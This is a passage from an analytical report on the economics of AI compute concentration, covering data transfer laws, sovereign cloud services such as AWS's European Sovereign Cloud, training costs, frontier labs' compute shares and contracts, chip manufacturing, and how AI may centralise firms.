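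p = r + s × (h − r)

If computing is cheaper at home, companies already do it there and the law changes nothing. If it is cheaper abroad, the law raises the average price, so companies buy less in total but do more of it at home. Total computing is proportional to (1/p)^(1/(1 − α)), where p is the average price and α determines how much extra output a company gets from extra computing. If α is one-half, total computing is proportional to 1/p².

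Suppose a unit of computing costs $1 abroad, and a company would buy 100 units if no law restricted sending personal data there. The table compares a country where domestic computing costs $1.20 per unit with one where it costs $3.

| Share that must stay at home | Total at $1.20 | Done at home at $1.20 | Total at $3 | Done at home at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 20% | 92 | 18 | 51 | 10 |
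| 50% | 83 | 41 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 80% | 74 | 59 | 15 | 12 |

In the cheaper country, raising the quota from 20% to 50% cuts total computing by 11% but more than doubles domestic computing. In the more expensive country, companies cut back so much that a quota above 50% reduces domestic computing too.

The model also includes a fixed cost of building at home, which has the same role as F in the site calculation. A large market can spread that cost over many customers, while a small one may get no data centre at all. This is consistent with the lack of a clear effect in smaller economies. Kässi and Lehdonvirta conclude that transfer laws favour countries already well placed to host data centres, while smaller and less connected countries pay the compliance costs and get little investment. The laws may therefore spread data centres among rich countries without helping poor ones much.

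*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2024) gives separate evidence that total computing can fall. It uses seven years of records from a global cloud company. After the GDPR took effect, European firms reduced the data they stored by 26% and the data they processed by 15% relative to similar American firms. The GDPR also limits how companies collect and use data within Europe, so the transfer rules can't account for all of the decline.

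### What the study leaves out about AI

Kässi and Lehdonvirta count data centres rather than AI chips, so a new data centre in their count might hold customer databases and have no machine that could run a large model. They point out that a country could gain data centres under a law restricting data transfers and still rely on foreign computing for frontier AI, especially where export controls limit its access to chips.

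A foreign AI developer can also comply with these laws without giving up control of its model. It can copy the weights in minutes to a data centre inside the country and answer requests there, so the personal data never leaves. The developer still sets the price and decides who may use the model.

The study can't show who built the extra data centres either. If the largest cloud companies built most of them, the laws may have strengthened those companies' position, because they can best afford a separate site in each country. European market shares give some reason to suspect this. In its proposal for the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the European Commission reports that EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and hasn't recovered. Three foreign companies now have over 70% of the market. Other causes could explain the fall, but the GDPR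 didn't prevent it.

### Local sites and foreign operators

In *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a study from Oxford and Aalto universities, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu ask separately how much AI computing is on a country's territory, which country the owners come from, and which country the chip suppliers come from. They examined nine large cloud companies that together have about 70% of the world market.

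ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of these companies' 225 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) had AI chips. The 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. Other reports of the research, including The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*, give 32 countries. The Daily Upside's *Location Bias* puts the share run by American and Chinese companies at 90%. The Decoder's counts give 95%, with 87 regions run by American companies, 39 by Chinese companies and 6 by European companies.

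A rough calculation from these numbers shows that AI regions are more concentrated by their operators' home country than by location. The Herfindahl index, which rises with concentration, is 0.52 by operators' home country and about 0.12 by location, if the EU counts as one place. The location figure is low because the regions are spread out, with 26 in the United States, 27 in the EU and 22 in China. South Africa was the only African country on the list. It had four AI sites, and iAfrica reports that American companies owned three and a Chinese company owned the fourth.

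Both indexes are imperfect. A region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand, which hides how much capacity is in the United States. The researchers also left out smaller local providers, so 90% is probably too high for the whole industry.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* weights projects by investment and finds a smaller but still large American share. American companies operate 18% of the 775 projects outside the United States, but these make up 48% of the total value. Among those described as AI projects, the American share of value is 56%. Projects operated by domestic companies make up 11% of the total value. The review found no named operator for projects worth another 36%, so either the American or the domestic share could be higher.

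The host government can enforce its laws at a local site, but the operator's home government may also have jurisdiction over the operator. International law lets states regulate their own companies' conduct abroad. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even when the data is stored in another country.

### Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud

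Cloud companies now sell services designed to address these worries. In January 2026, Amazon launched the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which is separate from its other cloud regions (*AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*, 2026). The service started in Germany, where Amazon plans to invest more than €7.8 billion.

According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, four German companies run the service, and only staff who live in the EU control its daily operations. AWS is gradually requiring these staff to be EU citizens as well. The service has its own network and security centre, and AWS says it has no critical dependence on infrastructure outside the EU. Customers in the EU sign contracts with an Amazon company in Luxembourg.

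The table compares the service with a cloud company that Europeans own.

| Aspect | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | European-owned cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Location | EU | EU |
| Daily control | EU residents | The European company |
| Ultimate owner | Amazon, an American company | European shareholders |
| AI chips | Mainly American designs | Mainly American designs |
| Legal reach | EU law and the CLOUD Act | EU law, and the CLOUD Act if it operates in the United States |

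In response to concerns about the CLOUD Act, AWS says it has not given the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States since it began reporting this in 2020. It also says that on many of its systems, its own staff have no technical means of reading customers' data. These protections are useful against spying, but they matter less if the US government orders Amazon to stop serving a customer, a risk that the European Commission also wants to address.

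The European Commission's proposed Act would make public bodies assess such risks and choose cloud services at one of four levels, defined in the *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Level 1 requires an EU provider with its infrastructure and customers' data in the EU. Level 2 adds safeguards against foreign access and disruption. Level 3 excludes foreign-controlled companies unless the Commission has approved an exception. Level 4 allows no exceptions. It also requires the provider to have effective control of all its software, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

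Amazon's service would probably have to compete at the two lower levels. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the CLOUD Act makes level 3 difficult for American companies, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. How much business this would move to European owners depends on how often public bodies demand the higher levels. The Commission's working assumption is that level 4 would apply to about 1% of workloads, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Irion and Zuzanna Warso expect the Act to preserve the status quo more than it opens the market. The Act was still a proposal on 18 November, when the European Parliamentary Research Service last reviewed its progress in *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

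None of the four levels covers hardware, so a European-owned company could meet level 4 with NVIDIA's chips. If it ran an open-weight model on them, no foreign cloud company or AI developer could switch the service off, but the company would still need American chips to expand.

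## Other causes of concentration: fixed costs, capital and chip supply

Even if no law restricted where chips or data could go and moving them cost nothing, few companies would develop frontier models, because a developer has to pay for training before it can sell the model's output. The cost of training has little to do with distance, so it may explain who owns frontier AI better than transport costs do.

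### Training as a fixed cost

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) divide the cost of an AI model into three parts: a large fixed cost for pre-training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each use, and a low running cost for each answer. The same model can edit a report, plan a holiday or find errors in a program, so its developer can spread the cost of pre-training over many markets as well as many customers.

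Suppose it costs $10 billion a year to keep a model at the frontier and $1 to generate a million tokens. The average cost per million tokens then depends mainly on how many tokens the company sells.

| Tokens sold per year | Training cost per million | Running cost per million | Total per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 trillion | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| 1,000 trillion | $10 | $1 | $11 |
| 100 trillion | $100 | $1 | $101 |

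The second developer can't make up its $9 disadvantage by moving closer to its customers, because sending them a million tokens of text already costs a small fraction of a cent.

The cost of training limits the number of developers. If customers together pay M above running costs, and each developer spends F on training, the market can support at most M/F developers of equal size. With M at $60 billion and F at $10 billion, the limit is six developers, which gives a Herfindahl index of 0.17. If training costs triple while the market doubles, the limit falls to four and the index rises to 0.25. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs increasingly push the market towards natural monopoly, but the market is growing too, and they don't know which will grow faster.

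Price competition reduces M. When several models are almost equally good, their developers cut prices towards running costs, and none of them recovers the cost of training. In late 2024, many observers thought the leading companies' prices barely covered their running costs. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early years of digital platforms, when many companies lost money until one or a few survivors dominated each market.

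Anthropic's accounts show how large fixed costs can be. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and new models. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts all compute and infrastructure costs at 55% of revenue, or about $9 billion, which is less than Kahn's two figures combined. Depending on the source, developing models cost roughly three to four times as much as running them. A rival with a tenth of Anthropic's revenue would have to spend four to six times its own revenue to match that research.

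### Imitation and falling costs

High fixed costs haven't produced a monopoly so far. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outranked the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard based on users' votes. Judging by the scores, users would prefer the top model to the second only 55% of the time. xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market.

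Matching an old model gets cheaper every year. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the compute used for frontier models has grown 4.1-fold a year and spending on it 3.09-fold, which implies that the price of a given amount of computation falls by about 25% a year. The compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost about $130 million. On these trends, the same computation would cost $56 million three years later, while a new frontier model would cost $3.8 billion. Better training methods, and training on a stronger model's answers, further reduce the cost of matching an older model.

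Imitation also shortens the time a developer has to recover its costs. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by months. If a model costs $10 billion and its developer can charge a premium for ten months, it needs to earn $1 billion a month above running costs to break even. If rivals catch up in five months, it needs $2 billion a month. Faster imitation gives customers more suppliers of slightly older models, but it may leave fewer companies able to pay for developing the next model.

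Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reports that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. This fits the idea that developers have to keep paying the fixed cost, but it is weak evidence of imitation. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about two and a half times its first-quarter revenue of $4.7 billion. With growth that fast, new models would have earned most of the money even without imitation. Many customers may also have switched from an older Claude model to a newer one, rather than to or from a competitor.

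Catching up in quality doesn't guarantee equal sales either. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

Korinek and Vipra also describe how a leader could pull ahead of its imitators. If a company's models speed up its research, better models will help it develop the next ones sooner, and it doesn't have to sell them to anyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the share prospectus to mean that Anthropic has made this its core business plan and warns that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. By contrast, the network effects that helped social media companies are weak here, because one person's chatbot doesn't improve much when other people start using it.

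### Who uses and who owns the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five developers have substantial amounts of frontier compute. If fixed costs alone decided the outcome, one company might have nearly all of it. The estimates cover research, training and inference, and express computing capacity as the number of NVIDIA H100s that would have the same peak speed.

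The companies' shares depend on how many chips were running worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take three months to go into service, or about 12 million if they take six.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
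|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | Not given | 38% | 51% |

Epoch AI concluded in May that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Its company estimates, published in September, support this unless chips take six months to install. The rest goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, and other uses of AI such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

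The September figures still describe the end of 2025, and the leaders' share has probably risen since. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Forecasts cited by Epoch AI imply that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have about four times as much computing power by the end of 2026, while the world total would roughly triple. Their combined share of the world total would then rise from 18% to 24%. If they kept growing that much faster than everyone else, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

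Chip ownership is more concentrated than chip use by these developers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's share at about 25%. The five owners therefore contribute at least 0.115 to the worldwide Herfindahl index, compared with 0.03 to 0.06 for the five developers in the table. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rank first and third by use, own very little of the hardware they use.

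### Capital and long contracts

A developer that rents chips still needs a lot of money. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's count. Companies worldwide are on course to spend almost $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. This spending takes up most of the operating profits of even the largest cloud companies.

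Cheap networks do little to lower that barrier, because linking training sites costs so little compared with building them.

Developers reserve capacity years in advance. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Zinner describes the other terms.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | When Anthropic can leave |
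|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | If Microsoft does the same; Anthropic can also cancel capacity that never arrives |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice, after fixed periods that end in early 2027 |

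Anthropic's compute commitments, including leases, total $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic's reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is $67 billion at an annual rate, so the company has to keep growing or use its savings to meet those payments. Most of its customers can cut their spending at short notice.

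These contracts favour companies that are already large. A supplier that has to order chips and build a data centre wants a customer who can promise payment for years, and a start-up with no revenue can't make a believable promise of $100 billion. The commitments are also a risk to Anthropic, which might have to pay for idle machines if demand fell. If Anthropic failed, there would be one fewer frontier developer, but its failure could release a large amount of capacity for others to rent cheaply.

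Some suppliers are also investors. In 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Amazon bought $5 billion and promised up to $15 billion more, in stages tied to the delivery of computing capacity. The agreements limit Google to 14.99% of the company and Amazon to 12%, though each investor can waive its own limit. Google and Amazon have influence mainly because Anthropic needs their chips and money, unlike the holding companies of the 1920s, which controlled power stations through votes.

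Korinek and Vipra worry that a cloud company with its own models could use such influence against a rival. Their main example was Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. That arrangement has since loosened, and OpenAI has signed contracts with Google and Amazon. Anthropic spreads its work over at least four suppliers, all of which develop their own models. It rents all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from SpaceXAI.

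Cheap data transmission makes it easier for Anthropic to use several suppliers, because its customers hardly notice whether their answers come from Indiana or Tennessee. This makes Anthropic less dependent on each supplier, but it doesn't give the company its own chips. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres.

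### Chip making

Advanced chips and the machines that make them are cheap to ship relative to their value, but that alone doesn't explain why so few companies make either. Phone apps cost almost nothing to distribute, yet a huge number of companies and individuals publish them, because writing an app can be cheap. A better explanation for chips has to include what it takes to produce them.

Lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon, is the most striking case. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced factories use. One machine weighs roughly 180 tonnes and costs more than $150 million. Shipping it by air at the average rate would cost about $680,000, less than 0.5% of its price.

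ASML depends on specialised suppliers. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf make the mirrors and lasers, respectively, and an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source. Cheap transport lets each supplier serve ASML from its own location, and lets ASML serve chipmakers on several continents. If moving a machine were prohibitively expensive, each region would have to have its own manufacturer or go without. A newcomer today would have access to the same transport, but it would have to reproduce decades of engineering and find suppliers able to match ASML's.

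Know-how also protects chip factories from rivals. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including NVIDIA's. A factory improves partly by making chips and finding out why some fail. Suppose it costs $18,000 to process a silicon disc with room for 60 large chips. If half of them work, each good chip costs $600, but if experience raises the proportion to 80%, each costs $375. A factory with more orders gets more practice, which lowers its costs and brings it more orders. Engineers hold much of this knowledge as teams, so a rival that buys the same machines may not get the same results.

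Scale adds to the problem because an advanced factory costs tens of billions of dollars before selling a chip. As with training, this favours a few producers that can spread the cost over worldwide demand, which cheap shipping lets them serve. There should therefore be very few factories, according to the calculation of the best number of sites. Know-how and the cost of entry must explain why those factories also have so few owners.

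Chip design is less concentrated than NVIDIA's market share suggests. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that NVIDIA had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips it sells for AI. That figure excludes Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that TPUs had the capacity of almost 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, or about a fifth of all the AI compute sold. A rich company can therefore design its own chips, but it usually still needs TSMC to make them.

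Governments are paying to spread chip making across more countries. Korinek and Vipra list more than $50 billion from the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, €43 billion under the European Chips Act and $47.5 billion in one Chinese state fund. But the new factories don't necessarily belong to new companies. TSMC's plant in Arizona, for example, moves some production out of Taiwan while keeping it under TSMC's control.

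High concentration doesn't prove that a company is abusing its position. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, draws on the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that efficient companies can win a large share of a market without weakening competition. TSMC may well have earned its share that way. Even if it did, dependence on one manufacturer still matters for who can get frontier AI.

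### Local knowledge and central decisions

AI could also concentrate the industries that use it. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning. A shopkeeper knows which customers are loyal and which stock is running low, and can't pass all of this on to a distant office in time, so the shopkeeper should make the decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think powerful AI weakens this argument because it turns more local knowledge into data that people can copy and send, and lets headquarters process much more of that data.

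Their model compares two ways of owning a business such as a chain of cafés. If the managers own their cafés, they have more reason to learn local tastes, because they keep something valuable if they fall out with headquarters. If headquarters owns the cafés, it can coordinate them better. When headquarters has access to local knowledge, central ownership is sure to be more efficient if:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

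N is the number of cafés and K is the number whose information headquarters can process. λ is the factor by which coordination raises the value of extra effort, and α is the fraction of that value a manager could achieve alone. The formula assumes the cafés are alike.

Suppose there are 100 cafés, λ is 1.5 and α is 0.2. If headquarters can process information from 20 cafés, the right-hand side is 6.0, far above 1.5. It falls below 1.5 only when headquarters can handle at least 81 cafés. Central ownership might become more efficient at a lower number, because the formula gives a sufficient but not a necessary condition. But in this model, if the knowledge stays in the managers' heads, the managers should own the cafés however much information headquarters can process.

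AI reduces the cost of putting a manager's knowledge into a form that headquarters can use, and of acting on it. This differs from a fall in the cost of sending data, since a café's sales figures have cost almost nothing to send for decades. AI's effect resembles that of better management technology in Oberfield and colleagues' model, which shifted sales to the most productive firms.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their early evidence comes mostly from retail. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The share of sales held by the four largest American retailers rose from under 15%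 in the 1970s to over 40%. In studies across industries, firms that invested more in information technology also grew larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

These examples show that computers can help move decisions to headquarters, but they predate today's AI, and retail chains had other reasons to grow. Large firms can also afford more technology, so their size may partly explain their use of technology, rather than the reverse. Much of the rise in national retail concentration came from chains entering new places, which could give shoppers in a given town more choice even as the number of independent retailers fell nationally.

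Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss exceptions to the argument. People may keep an advantage in rare cases with little data, or in work that depends on dexterity or reading someone's mood. Some decisions have to happen within milliseconds, too fast for a distant computer. Laws may require a licensed professional to decide, or restrict the pooling of personal data, and many people will want a human judge even if a machine could do the job. Local decisions may also work better when conditions change quickly.

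AI can also spread knowledge outwards. An independent café, for example, could rent a model that plans its stock as skilfully as a chain's headquarters would. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this possibility but still expect centralisation where the parts of a business depend heavily on one another. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because in its theoretical model more competent AI doesn't change the size that firms prefer when the mix of workers is held fixed. That size depends on how well a firm's members coordinate.

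Larger customers would affect AI developers in turn. A chain might choose one AI supplier for all 100 cafés, where independent owners would have chosen several between them. But the chain would also have more bargaining power over price and more money to run an open-weight model itself.
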